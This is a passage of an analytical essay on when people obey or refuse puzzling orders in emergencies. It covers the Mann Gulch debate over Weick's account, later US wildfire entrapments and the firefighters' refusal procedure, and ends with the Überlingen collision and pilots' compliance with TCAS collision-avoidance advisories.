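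Dodge also said that when he rejoined the crew at about 5:40, he had Hellman check that everyone was together and then stay at the end of the line. That repaired the first break in the chain of roles fifteen minutes before Dodge lit the escape fire. The turnaround may have undone the repair, because reversing a line puts its last man at the front. This would fit Dodge's memory of Hellman being near him at the end, though Sallee remembered otherwise. If Dodge was right, nobody at the back was passing on the final order, as Weick supposes, but this was because of the retreat, not Dodge's earlier absence.

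Weick goes furthest beyond the evidence when he writes that the crew heard the last order as the ravings of someone who had "gone nuts". Holt and Cornelissen trace the phrase to Sallee, who was describing his reaction to seeing Dodge enter the fire and lie down, not his reaction to the order. Rumsey, the only other witness from the crew, remembered thinking the fire was a good idea. Weick also counts fifteen men who rejected the order, although Rothermel's later calculations suggest four of them were probably too far ahead to hear it.

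### The quarrel over Weick's method

Basbøll (2015), in *Error and Blame, part 3*, attributes these errors to a low standard of proof. He quotes a later essay in which Weick wrote that "we all want stories that work", and objects that a story can work for managers without being true. He also criticizes the analysis for covering only what happened on the hillside and leaving out the policy that put the men there. Holt and Cornelissen similarly ask why anyone was fighting the fire instead of letting it burn out. Both criticisms are fair, but they concern the decision to send the crew more than the crew's response to Dodge.

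By Basbøll's count, Weick answered him twice, in fewer than 500 words altogether. Tim Vogus, another scholar in the field, told Basbøll that a "right/wrong frame" was "unnecessarily limited" and hoped for a "collaborative synthesis". That does not answer the objection, because whether the men kept their tools until Dodge's order is a question of fact. Weick's admirers can point to his influence on firefighters. Butcher, in a 2026 article for the Academy of Management, quotes one who credits the wildland fire community with showing decades ago that his ideas help people manage uncertainty. His ideas may be useful in training even if they describe the 1949 fire badly.

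Basbøll overreaches too. He writes that Weick "cooked the data", but the discrepancies show only carelessness, which Basbøll allows may have been the cause. He also accuses Weick of blaming Dodge for the deaths, but Weick writes that the "multiple failures of leadership" may have resulted from poor training or a culture of individual work, and that even the best leaders can suffer when structures break down. Basbøll's better-known charge of plagiarism, which Weick disputed, concerns a different story about soldiers lost in the Alps. In *Cold Missouri Waters*, Basbøll (2009) states that he does not extend that charge to the Mann Gulch paper.

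In *A Demonstration*, a plan for a new paper, Basbøll even proposes that sensemaking "played no decisive role" in the deaths. This may be true of any men who never heard the order, but it is hard to accept for those who ran past Dodge, because they had a probable refuge within reach. Some of them probably died because they did not recognise it, even if they had not panicked or forgotten who they were.

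### Simpler explanations of the refusal

The men may have judged sensibly given what they knew. Introna argues that the crew's sense of the situation never collapsed: "The ridge made sense, the escape fire did not." Their training favoured the ridge, and the ridge looked close. Dodge said that most of them had never been on a fire, and doubted that any had ever had to act to save his own life. Dodge was 33 and had landed hard that afternoon. Introna suggests that he could not imagine outrunning the fire, while fit young men could.

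Rumsey's testimony supports this reading. Speaking of the escape fire, he told the Board, "If I had fully realized it I probably would have gone right in." He said this after learning that the method worked, but he was describing a gap in his knowledge and said nothing about doubting Dodge's authority. Introna claims only that the ridge was the obvious choice for men with their experience, not that it was the better one.

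*Ecological Sensemaking* (Whiteman and Cooper, 2011) reanalyses the Mann Gulch evidence and concludes that people who can't read subtle signs in their natural surroundings have a hidden vulnerability. A summary of the research from the Rotterdam School of Management goes further, stating that the survivors were the ones who could make sense of the natural world. That fits Dodge but not Sallee and Rumsey, who did not understand the escape fire and lived because they found a gap in the rock. The general point is better supported than the claim about survivors, since people who knew grass fires, such as Henry Thol, already understood the method.

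A simpler possibility is that nobody could have understood the order in time. By Rothermel's estimate, the men had at most fifteen seconds to grasp that walking into one fire would protect them from a much larger one. Sallee and Rumsey did not make out the instruction. This explanation fits the men closest to Dodge less well, since the one who answered "To hell with this" had apparently heard something. But he might have been talking about the main fire.

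Stress may also have driven the men back to what they had practised most. Weick accepts this, citing a 1959 study by Barthol and Ku of people who reverted under stress to the behaviour they had learned first. He attributes the men's level of fear to their weakened ties to one another. The rival explanation is that stress would have had the same effect on a close crew that trusted its foreman. Dodge may have been following his training too, like the men who ran for the ridge, because he had learned to get into a burned area if he could. He may therefore not be a counterexample, even though he did something new under the same pressure and Weick writes that his invention "should not have happened".

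### What evidence would decide between them

The explanations give different answers about what would have led the men to follow Dodge.

| Explanation | What should make a crew follow the order | Evidence from Mann Gulch |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and trust collapsed | Knowing the foreman well, even if he explains nothing | The men hardly knew Dodge |
| The men judged sensibly on what they knew | Learning beforehand why burned ground protects, even from a stranger | Rumsey said he would probably have gone in if he had understood |
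| There was too little time | Getting the same order a few minutes earlier, within earshot | Rumsey heard nothing and Sallee three words |
| Stress brought out practised responses | Having drilled the manoeuvre, even without a reason for it | The men had drilled for other escapes but not this one |

The case can't separate these explanations, because the crew lacked everything in the middle column at once, but simulated emergencies could. Trainers might give one group of crews a foreman they had worked with for weeks, another an explanation that morning, another a drill and another an extra minute, then compare how many people in each group followed a strange order. The most informative group would be those who knew their foreman well but had never heard of an escape fire, because Weick's theory implies that many of them would follow him, whereas Introna's reading gives no reason to expect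 it. Trainers could also ask those who ran what they thought the order meant. If they had understood it and run anyway, stress would be the likelier cause.

The existing evidence suggests that Sallee and Rumsey had too little time and too little knowledge to make sense of the order. Neither man could make out what Dodge wanted, and everything they had learned favoured heading for the ridge. But people often follow orders they don't understand, and Weick offers a reason why these men had nothing else to rely on when they didn't understand this one. It is impossible to know whether his explanation applies to the men who may have heard Dodge clearly, because none of them survived to testify.

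### Trusting a foreman one hardly knows

People can still follow an order that makes no sense to them because of the giver's rank or because of what they know about the giver. The smokejumpers had relied on the foreman's rank, which was enough to coordinate their constantly changing crews as long as the work stayed routine. Weick argues that when the work stopped being routine, Dodge could not count on his men "to trust him, question him, or pay attention to him", because they didn't know him and it was too late to change that.

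Strangers can build some of this trust quickly if they do it early. Weick cites Robert Ginnett's study of airline captains whose colleagues in charge of checking pilots had rated them as excellent or less good at leading teams. The excellent captains talked less, listened more and spent little time on routine tasks, and their briefings were no longer than the others'. One told his crew that the airline assigned seats by seniority, "not on the basis of competence", and asked them to speak up about anything he had missed. Dodge's crew spent about an hour collecting equipment and eating before it set off, which was long enough for a conversation of this kind. However, the ratings reflect only other pilots' opinions of the captains, so they don't show whether a crew would follow such a captain's order to walk through flames.

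Weick also doesn't want crews simply to obey. Self-respect is one of Campbell's three conditions because people must also trust their own observations. Weick's example is the collision at Tenerife airport, where a KLM captain began his take-off without clearance. His copilot strongly suspected that another aircraft was on the runway but said nothing. The captain's intact authority made it easier for his crew to go along with his mistake.

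The theory therefore explains how people come to trust an order much better than whether they should. If the men had known and trusted Dodge, more of them might have joined him in the ashes. But fifteen minutes earlier they had followed his order to go down the gulch, which led them towards the fire.

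## What do other fires show about obeying and refusing orders?

People retell the story of Mann Gulch because refusing an order there was fatal, so it can't show how crews should treat orders in general. At other American fires, some crews obeyed and survived, others obeyed and died, and others pulled out of an assignment unharmed.

### Pulaski's tunnel, 1910

The closest parallel to Dodge's order comes from August 1910, when fires burned about three million acres of the northern Rockies. Edward Pulaski, a US Forest Service ranger, was leading some 45 men towards Wallace, Idaho, when flames surrounded them. According to The Spokesman-Review, he considered sheltering in the War Eagle Mine but decided it was too far away, and took the men into the Nicholson tunnel. When the timbers near its entrance began to smoulder, Pulaski hung wet blankets over them and scooped up muddy water with his hat.

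Pulaski ordered the men to lie face down in a mine tunnel that was filling with smoke. Most people would want to leave, and the men could not check whether the air would last longer than the fire. In Pulaski's account, quoted by Baar (2020) in *History of the Northwest*, one man tried to rush outside, "which would have meant certain death". Pulaski drew his revolver and said he would shoot the next man who tried to leave.

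The fire raged for about five hours. A Forest Service report puts the deaths in the tunnel at five, while the inscription in the Historical Marker Database's *The Great Fire of 1910* gives six. Accounts also differ on the location, with an oral history from Northern Arizona University placing the scene in the War Eagle Mine.

Pulaski's order was probably the best one available, though roughly one in eight of the men who followed it died. But the claim that leaving meant certain death comes from Pulaski himself, in an account that The Spokesman-Review's *1910 forest fires sparked Pulaski's fame* dates to 1923, thirteen years after the fire. His method also had a drawback, because the revolver would have kept the men inside just as well if he had chosen a tunnel with no air.

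### The Butte fire, 1985

On 29 August 1985 the Butte fire ran up a valley in Idaho towards crews who were building a fireline on the ridge above. It burned over about 118 people. Forty-five took refuge in a large clearcut. The other 73 lay on two patches of bulldozed ground under fire shelters, which are small reflective tents that firefighters carry folded on their belts. Everyone survived, and five spent the night in hospital. Rothermel and his colleague Robert Mutch report in *Behavior of the Life-Threatening Butte Fire* that investigators estimated at least 60 of the 73 would have died without the shelters and the cleared ground.

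These crews were familiar with fire shelters, though lying down under a sheet of foil in front of flames 200 feet high goes against instinct. The Forest Service had made carrying a shelter compulsory in 1977. Tracy Dunford, who led one of the crews, recalls in the Salmon-Challis National Forest's *Butte Fire Staff Ride Preliminary Study* that his men had already retreated to cleared areas at least twice on this fire. Rothermel also credits the crews' discipline, their leaders and radio contact, so the case can't show how much the training achieved by itself. A bulldozer operator without this training was staggering around his machine until Ken Dougherty, a prison inmate on Dunford's crew, ran out and got him under cover.

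The crews could check very little through the smoke and tall timber. Jim Steele, the supervisor on that part of the line, asked twice by radio about the thickening smoke and heard that the fires were "several air miles away". The aircraft that had kept watch on earlier days were busy with a controlled burn elsewhere. One of Steele's colleagues, Jack Ebberts, then walked out along the ridge and found that what he could see didn't match what the man on the radio was describing. He concluded that they were looking at different columns of smoke and that his was much closer, so Steele called the crews below him up the hill. They got only as far as the lower clearing before the fire reached them, but that was far enough for them to survive.

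Those clearings existed because of an order that had looked excessive. Bill Williams, who was in charge of operations, wanted the safety zones larger, and a bulldozer operator called the idea crazy because they were already huge. The operator was still widening one of them when the fire arrived, and he survived in a shelter. Afterwards he said he would make them "twice as big". Even that would have been too small under the rule firefighters use today. The *Incident Response Pocket Guide* (NWCG, 2025) sets the distance between people and flames at four times the flame height, or 800 feet for 200-foot flames. The lower clearing was about 300 feet square, so nobody in it could get more than 150 feet from the edge. Williams's order was easy to follow despite the operator's doubts, because if it had been wrong, the crew would only have wasted some bulldozing.

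Two other crews left early and so did not need their shelters. They were hotshots, highly trained crews who do some of the hardest work on large fires. At about ten in the morning, their superintendents noticed smoke columns growing. They took humidity readings and pulled their people back to the clearcut when humidity had fallen to around 20 percent. Dunford describes this as refusing the assignment. There was no procedure for refusing, and he says it was "at least culturally awkward and, at most, professionally risky". Williams has never understood why the crews who saw the hotshots leave did not go too, but he suspects they thought that he, Williams, was watching out for them.

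Steele also describes a crew that ran for a road instead of using shelters and finished "bent over with fire shooting over their backs". Rothermel wrote that nobody tried to run, though he may have meant only the crews in the clearings. If Steele is right, people at the same fire survived by obeying, by leaving early and by running at the last moment, so survival alone does not show that a decision was sound.

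### South Canyon, 1994

The South Canyon fire killed 14 firefighters on Storm King Mountain, Colorado, on 6 July 1994. The crews had hours to judge one instruction and almost no time to judge a very different one.

In the morning, the leaders decided to dig a fireline downhill towards the fire. Everyone knew this was dangerous. Weick's *South Canyon Revisited* reports that one smokejumper asked where the safe areas were and was told "there really aren't any". Another, Quentin Rhoades, decided not to go down, but when he saw others start digging, he concluded that he must have missed something, since he had not been on a fire for almost two years. Weick's explanation is that people who have publicly committed themselves to a risky course look for reasons to believe it is safe. NWCG's *South Canyon Fire* recounts that a flare-up later drove some of the smokejumpers back up the line, and they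 discussed their concerns. They went back down after a helicopter dropped water.

This was wrongful compliance by people who understood the danger and had time to act on it. The work was familiar, and anyone there could see that the slope had no safe areas. Rhoades took his colleagues' willingness to dig as evidence that they knew something he didn't, but some of them had the same doubts.

That afternoon the fire swept up the slope beneath them. Two men near the top, Kevin Erickson and Brad Haugh, shouted to the firefighters climbing the line to drop their tools and run. Twelve people died there. Putnam (1996), in *The Collapse of Decisionmaking and Organizational Structure on Storm King Mountain*, writes that the firefighters kept their packs and tools even when people yelled at them to let go. Searchers found one of the dead with a saw handle in his hand. Putnam, an equipment specialist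 with the Forest Service, had calculated that the firefighters could have moved 15 to 20 percent faster without their packs and tools.

Weick imagines a hotshot hearing strangers shout "run" at the end of a badly organised day and thinking "they're probably exaggerating". No evidence supports this, because none of the twelve survived. Erickson's statement, which High Country News reprinted, suggests they were exhausted. He said the group was about 75 yards away, looked tired and was "moving as fast as they could". He didn't say whether they had heard him.

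The instruction also competed with the crew's training to open their fire shelters. James Thrash, at the head of the line, and Roger Roth both stopped to do so. Haugh told reporters that he had seen people tugging at their shelters as they ran, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Nobody can run at full speed and deploy a shelter at the same time. Weick points out that someone unable to choose between the two may keep doing what they are already doing, which here was walking uphill with tools. He also suggests that the hotshots died partly because they stayed together and all did the same thing, which fits poorly with his own account of Thrash and Roth stopping.

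Other people on the mountain survived for reasons that had little to do with good judgement. Twenty-three escaped from the ridge down the drainage to the east. Putnam calls this route "a potential death trap" and thinks they chose it out of habit, because they had walked in along it. Two helicopter crew members refused to follow them and ran along the ridge, and both died.

### Thirtymile, 2001, and Yarnell Hill, 2013

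The Thirtymile fire burned through a canyon in Washington state on 10 July 2001, killing four firefighters on a rocky slope above a road where others survived. The U.S. Forest Service (2001) appointed a board to recommend ways to prevent similar accidents. Accounts conflict over whether the supervisor had told the people on the rocks to come down to the road. If he had and they heard him, they died after refusing an order, as firefighters did at Mann Gulch. If he hadn't, they had no order to refuse, so their deaths aren't evidence about obedience.

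The Yarnell Hill fire in Arizona involved a puzzling decision rather than a puzzling order. On 30 June 2013, the Granite Mountain Hotshots were standing on burned ground, where the fire could not reach them. Nineteen of them then set out across unburned brush towards a ranch that firefighters had called "bomb proof". A ridge blocked their view of the fire, which caught them about a quarter of a mile from the ranch. They had not radioed their exact position, although an air tanker was circling overhead. The official investigators found no negligence or breach of policy.

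Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020), in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, suggest that the fire changed the weather around it faster than the men could understand what was happening, so each change forced them to make sense of the situation again. That may explain why they misjudged how much time they had, but not why they left the burned ground at all. None of the men who made the move survived to say who proposed it or whether anyone objected.

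Still, the Yarnell Hill fire is a reason not to expect too much from a close crew. Unlike Dodge's men, the Granite Mountain crew was established and fully qualified, and all nineteen went together.

| Fire | Order or decision | Was it familiar, and what could people check? | Response and result | In dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulaski's tunnel, 1910 | Lie down in a smoky tunnel | Probably unfamiliar; no way to check the air | Most stayed, under threat; five or six died | Number of deaths; which mine |
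| Butte, 1985 | Get into fire shelters | Familiar from training; flames in plain view by then | 73 obeyed and lived | Whether another crew ran |
| South Canyon, morning | Dig fireline downhill | Familiar work; lack of safe areas was visible | Crews complied despite doubts; 12 later died on the line | Why the doubters went along |
| South Canyon, last minutes | Drop tools and run | Against habit; no time to check | Many kept their tools; 12 died | Whether they heard or could go faster |
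| Thirtymile, 2001 | Possibly, come down to the road | Unclear | Four died on the rocks | Whether anyone gave the order |
| Yarnell Hill, 2013 | Leave burned ground for a ranch | An ordinary move; a ridge hid the fire | 19 went and died | Why they left; whether anyone objected |

### The procedure for turning down an assignment

American wildland firefighters now have the written procedure that the hotshots at Butte lacked. It takes up two pages of the pocket guide, and NWCG (2026) reports distributing more than 300,000 copies of the current edition. Firefighters' annual safety refresher also includes a 30-minute session on the procedure, called *How to Properly Refuse Risk*.

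Under the NWCG guide, everyone has "the right and obligation" to report safety problems. A firefighter who thinks an assignment is unsafe must also try to find a safer way to do it. If the firefighter and the supervisor can't agree on an alternative, the firefighter may turn the assignment down. The accepted grounds are that the job violates safe work practices, the conditions make it unsafe, the firefighter lacks the qualifications or experience, or the equipment is defective.

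A firefighter who refuses a job tells the supervisor directly, and the supervisor must immediately notify the safety officer or, if there isn't one, someone more senior. The refusal does not stop the operation, and the supervisor may still ask another crew to do the job, but must tell that crew that someone has turned it down and why.

This would have suited the morning at South Canyon well. The smokejumpers had a specific objection, time to discuss it, and somewhere safer to stand while they did. If one crew had formally declined, the next would have learned the reason before starting to dig. That would have helped someone like Rhoades, who saw his colleagues digging but couldn't tell that they had doubts.

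The procedure is much less suited to the last seconds of an emergency. It depends on conversation, and according to the same guide, a fire can overrun a crew as little as five minutes after blowing up. More importantly, a firefighter who turns down an assignment usually stays somewhere safer than where the supervisor wanted to send them. Once the fire is close, there may be no safer place, as at Mann Gulch.

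The four grounds could even support the wrong choice. Dodge's men had no experience of escape fires, and conditions on the slope were plainly unsafe, so they could have cited two of the grounds as reasons to stay out of the ashes. The grounds concern whether the proposed action is dangerous, but in the last seconds people need to know whether it is more dangerous than what they would otherwise do.

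It is also unclear how freely firefighters use the procedure. Putnam cited Patrick Withen, a smokejumper and sociologist, who had found that firefighters could not "just say no" without formal or informal penalties. Dunford believes that events like the Butte fire have changed this. Under the guide, supervisors should take concerns seriously, but the person refusing should still justify the refusal. The guide's list of hazardous attitudes includes both "disregard of the team effort" and being "afraid to speak up or disagree", so a firefighter who doubts an order may reasonably worry about either.

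### Why fatality reports cannot give rates

Comparing how many people died in these cases after crews obeyed and after they refused would mean little, because investigators write reports when something has gone badly wrong. Suppose crews received 1,000 doubtful orders, obeyed 900 and refused 100, and people died in 1% of those cases either way. Investigators would write nine reports about crews who obeyed and one about a crew who refused. Someone who read only the reports might conclude that obeying was nine times as dangerous, although the risk was the same.

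Sound refusals are especially easy to miss. We know about the hotshots at Butte largely because the fire trapped other people nearby. If every crew had withdrawn with them, it would have looked like an ordinary retreat. The refusal procedure also leaves an incomplete record, because the pocket guide calls for a report to the national safety systems only if the hazard remains unresolved or someone has acted unsafely. A refusal that persuades the supervisor to fix the problem may therefore never reach those systems.

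Cases where people complied and were lucky go unnoticed in the same way. If the wind had stayed light at South Canyon, the smokejumpers would have finished their line, and their decision to go back down after the flare-up would have looked like good judgement. Such luck can also mislead the crews themselves. Dunford says that his crew's earlier retreats at Butte had gone well enough to make them complacent about the size of the clearings.

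Reports on entrapments without deaths provide a little evidence. Eight weeks before the Butte fire's major run, more than 80 firefighters used shelters at the Lake Mountain fire, also in Idaho, and the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Lake Mountain Fire Entrapment 1985* records no injuries. Art Jukkala and Putnam, in *Forest Fire Shelters Save Lives*, report that most of those firefighters were not in mortal danger, although the shelters probably saved a few lives. In one clearing, a supervisor and two colleagues stayed outside to calm the young crews. The supervisor came away with what felt like sunburn. He still thought everyone else had needed a shelter, partly because he doubted he could have controlled their panic otherwise. Reports rarely include people who were in the same place but did not take the protective action. The experience of these three suggests that some of the compliance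 was unnecessary but did little harm.

The reports also contain little about why people obeyed or refused. Putnam complained that investigation teams usually included specialists in weather, fuels and equipment but no psychologist or sociologist. The South Canyon investigators dropped a suggestion that psychological and social causes might have mattered. Putnam also estimated that fires trapped about 30 firefighters in an average season, so the famous cases are a small and unusual sample even of the emergencies that crews failed to avoid.

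Such cases can still disprove general rules. "Always follow the leader" fails at South Canyon, where experienced people followed their leader into a place they knew had no escape. "Never follow an order that frightens you" fails at Butte. The cases can also show what people could have known and when. At South Canyon, people could have seen in the morning that safe areas were missing, and at Butte the hotshots measured the drying air hours before the fire reached the ridge. By the time anyone was shouting orders, crews could check almost nothing.

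## What happens when a machine gives the order and the rule is to obey it?

Firefighters have to judge each puzzling order as it comes, but regulators have decided in advance how airline pilots must respond to one when a collision is less than a minute away. Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which can issue a spoken and displayed instruction, such as "climb", called a resolution advisory (RA). International rules require pilots to follow an RA at once, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. The rule came after a 2002 collision over southern Germany, in which one crew followed its RA and the other followed the controller's instruction.

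### How TCAS chooses an instruction

TCAS relies on transponders, which are radios that reply automatically when another radio queries them. TCAS queries nearby aircraft, up to 40 nautical miles ahead, and uses the replies to work out each one's distance, direction, altitude and closing speed. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the 2002 collision, explains that TCAS then estimates how many seconds remain until the aircraft are closest. None of this depends on the controller, so TCAS can catch a conflict that the controller has missed.

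Above 20,000 feet, the crew first hears "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. They should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the traffic display isn't precise enough to steer by. If the vertical gap still looks too small at 35 seconds, TCAS issues an RA. To choose the direction, it projects the other aircraft's path and compares climbing with descending. It picks the one that should leave enough height between the two aircraft, preferably without either crossing the other's altitude. All RAs are vertical, directing the crew to climb, descend, level off, or keep within certain vertical speeds. A basic climb or descend RA calls for 1,500 feet a minute.

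When two aircraft with TCAS are in conflict and both units issue resolution advisories (RAs), the units exchange messages so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The units keep reassessing the encounter and can call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the direction if the first instruction isn't working.

### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was taking cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near Lake Constance, in airspace controlled from Zurich.

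One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic while a colleague rested, which was normal at night. He repeatedly had to go to a second screen ten feet away to handle an unexpected late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on radar and called three times but couldn't get through.

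| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet, quickly |
| 38 | Pilot in command calls "Descend!" | | |
| 36 | RA: climb | RA: descend. Captain begins to comply | |
| 29 | | | Repeats his instruction |
| 25 | Crew acknowledges it | | |
| 22 | | RA: increase descent | |
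| 19 | | | Reports traffic at "2 o'clock", at 36,000 feet |
| 13 | | Crew reports "TCAS descend" | Busy on another frequency |
| 8 | RA: increase climb | | |
| 5 | Copilot: "It says 'climb'" | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had no duties on this flight and was sitting behind the two pilots at the controls. When the RA came, he pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. One of the pilots answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" He brought up the RA again five seconds before the collision. On the Boeing, the first officer had gone to the lavatory, so the captain had nobody to debate with.

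The Tupolev's crew had conflicting instructions from the controller and the collision-avoidance system, and no way to verify either. The controller had spoken first, and they had begun to descend two seconds before the RA. Seventeen seconds after the RA, he told them the other aircraft was above them and to their right, when it was approaching from the left and already leaving the altitude he gave. Russia later argued that the crew could not have climbed after hearing this. The message may help explain why they kept descending, but it doesn't explain why they hadn't climbed before it came.

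The controller's instruction might well have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev would have passed beneath it. A simulation showed that the original resolution advisories (RAs) would also have worked if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different sources. The Boeing's captain descended exactly as TCAS required, but the Tupolev, which should have been climbing under its own RA, was descending too.

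TCAS might have prevented the Überlingen collision by reversing its instructions, but it didn't. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by the European air traffic organisation, describes a weakness in the version introduced in 1999. The software failed to reverse its instructions if two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as they might when one crew was following a controller. The Überlingen aircraft descended together in much this way. A later version, 7.1, can detect that one crew isn't complying and reverse the instruction to the crew that is.

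### Which instruction had priority?

The German accident investigators (the BFU) concluded that both crews had followed the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev's operations manual called the correct execution of controllers' instructions "the most important tool" and TCAS an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual drew on an FAA circular that the investigators considered unambiguous about following resolution advisories (RAs).

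The TCAS manufacturer's guide for pilots was less clear. It described TCAS as "a backup to the ATC (Air Traffic Control) system", which probably meant that TCAS takes over when the controller has failed, but a pilot could equally take it to mean that the controller comes first. The guide also stressed that crews should follow TCAS when the two conflicted. The investigators listed the Tupolev crew's descent as an immediate cause of the collision and the contradictory international and company rules as a systemic cause.

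Three months after the collision, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow RAs. ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003 to give an RA priority over a controller's instruction. The BFU did not think a rule would be enough. *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) lists its further recommendations from May 2004, including better training to increase pilots' confidence in the system, a rewritten manufacturer's manual, and automatic transmission of RAs to controllers. Automatic transmission would have helped the controller in Zurich, who never learned that either crew had received an RA.

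IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, which represents the airline industry's position, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately and as indicated, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. EUROCONTROL adds that warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence. The IATA guidance is somewhat ambiguous because it also requires crews to adhere to company procedures, "which may differ from the above". The United States allows a wider exception. According to *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017), American crews may decline an RA if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep safely clear.

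### How often do pilots comply?

Crews often fly RAs badly, even though the rule is simple, pilots know why it exists, and nearly all of those who answered EUROCONTROL's questions about training had practised responding to RAs.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 initial RAs, about one for every 7,000 hours. The study examined the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds, but the radar messages held too little information to judge whether pilots complied with 144 of these.

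Their stricter method compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one at fixed times after the RA. At eight seconds, pilots had flown only 38 percent of RAs correctly, and 34 percent of the aircraft were moving in the opposite direction. Most of the pilots of those aircraft were probably just slow to respond, rather than maneuvering against the RA.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when it gets a "level off" RA. TCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot takes five seconds to react and then changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet a minute every second. A pilot who does exactly this will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute at the end of the eight seconds, and won't be level until a little after nine. The stricter method can count this as flying the wrong way. Even from level flight, reaching 1,500 feet a minute with the same response takes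 8.1 seconds. The FAA describes the Boeing captain's response at Überlingen as standard, though it took about twelve seconds.

The more lenient method allows for the reaction time, the limit on acceleration and the aircraft's original vertical speed. A pilot passes if the aircraft is changing vertical speed as fast as TCAS assumes, even if it hasn't reached the target speed yet.

| Method and time after the RA | Correct | Too weak or no response | Opposite | Excessive |
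|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| Stricter, 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Stricter, 16 seconds | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| Gentler, 8 seconds | 55% | 40% | 1% | 4% |
| Gentler, 12 seconds | 54% | 34% | 1% | 11% |

Deliberate defiance therefore looks rare, but nearly half the responses were still wrong even when pilots were allowed a fair amount of time to respond. Pilots did worst on climb and descend RAs, the kind issued at Überlingen, and flew only about a third of them correctly at best by either method. By the more lenient method, almost a quarter of the pilots who received one had made no measurable response after eight seconds.

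Whether the aircraft is already climbing or descending may affect how pilots respond. When TCAS ordered a climb, 40 percent of pilots who were already climbing responded correctly, compared with 25 percent of those who were descending, as the Tupolev was. Michalski and Drozdowski report a similar pattern for orders to descend, but their own figures show that pilots who were climbing did slightly better than those already descending.

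Radar data are imprecise because each position update covers about four seconds, so the pilots may have had more time than the study's figures indicate. Other studies use looser standards and get different results. Londner and Moss cite American radar data in which pilots complied with 41 percent of climb RAs and 59 percent of descend RAs. In their own analysis, a pilot needed only to reach 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds to count as complying.

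The danger this causes is harder to estimate. Londner and Moss cite an analysis that found 51 percent of American RAs occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Many poor responses therefore do no harm. In the closest European encounters, vertical separation averaged 407 feet in the four cases where pilots flew a descend RA correctly and 60 feet in the two where they flew the opposite way. It is unsurprising that correct responses left more separation, but six cases are too few to establish how much difference they make.

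Associations of pilots and controllers were more concerned by an earlier edition of the European study, calling the trend of non-compliance "alarming", according to FlightGlobal.

### Why do pilots disregard an RA?

For its 2017 study, EUROCONTROL had asked pilots in a survey what they were thinking, which radar can't show. Of the 3,800 who responded, 1,387 had received an RA in the previous five years. About 15 percent of those who went on to the next questions had been involved in at least one RA that the crew did not follow precisely or could not follow. EUROCONTROL estimates from their answers that crews failed to follow about 11 percent of RAs, a much smaller share than the radar study suggests. Pilots may be reluctant to report breaking a rule, and many probably don't know that they responded too slowly or too gently.

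Of the 131 pilots who gave a reason, 59 said they had seen the other aircraft and chosen to avoid it by eye. Another 20 said the RA ended before they could respond, and 14 were too close to the ground. Only six distrusted TCAS, and five put a controller's instruction first. EUROCONTROL thinks about 38 percent of the cases may have been legitimate, including those near the ground and those where the RA was too brief.

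Pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and they can easily misjudge its height or what it will do next. Seeing it still feels like verification because it doesn't rely on TCAS. EUROCONTROL describes a regional jet that received a climb RA on its approach to land. The pilot could see an ultralight aircraft, judged that it was already above him, and descended. The ultralight was 200 feet below him. The two aircraft passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

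But visual contact can't be the whole explanation. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots also followed RAs poorly at high altitude, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft. Above 29,000 feet, by the stricter method, pilots had correctly followed only 4 of 28 climb RAs at eight seconds.

One of EUROCONTROL's cases is closer to Mann Gulch, because the RA itself looked wrong. A Boeing 777 was descending to 4,000 feet when a small jet, whose crew had missed an instruction to stop at 3,000 feet, climbed towards it. The 777's crew heard "descend, crossing descend", which meant going down through the other aircraft's altitude. The captain saw on his display that the traffic was below him and thought descending would bring them closer. He levelled off instead, and the aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and 100 to 200 feet apart vertically.

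TCAS had presumably projected that the small jet, climbing at 3,300 feet a minute, would be above the 777 by the time they met, which would make underneath the safest place for the 777. The captain was judging by the jet's current position. EUROCONTROL attributes his decision partly to lack of training. In its survey, 2,254 pilots said their training had covered a descend RA, but only 835 said it had covered a crossing descend. An RA can therefore be unfamiliar even to a pilot who knows the rule well.

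Some crews still follow the controller instead of TCAS. In another case, the crew of a business jet had begun to follow a climb RA when a controller told them to descend. They obeyed him without mentioning the RA. The controller realised what was happening and told them to "follow TCAS". Six seconds later the jet passed an Airbus 50 feet away vertically and 0.6 nautical miles away horizontally.

### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

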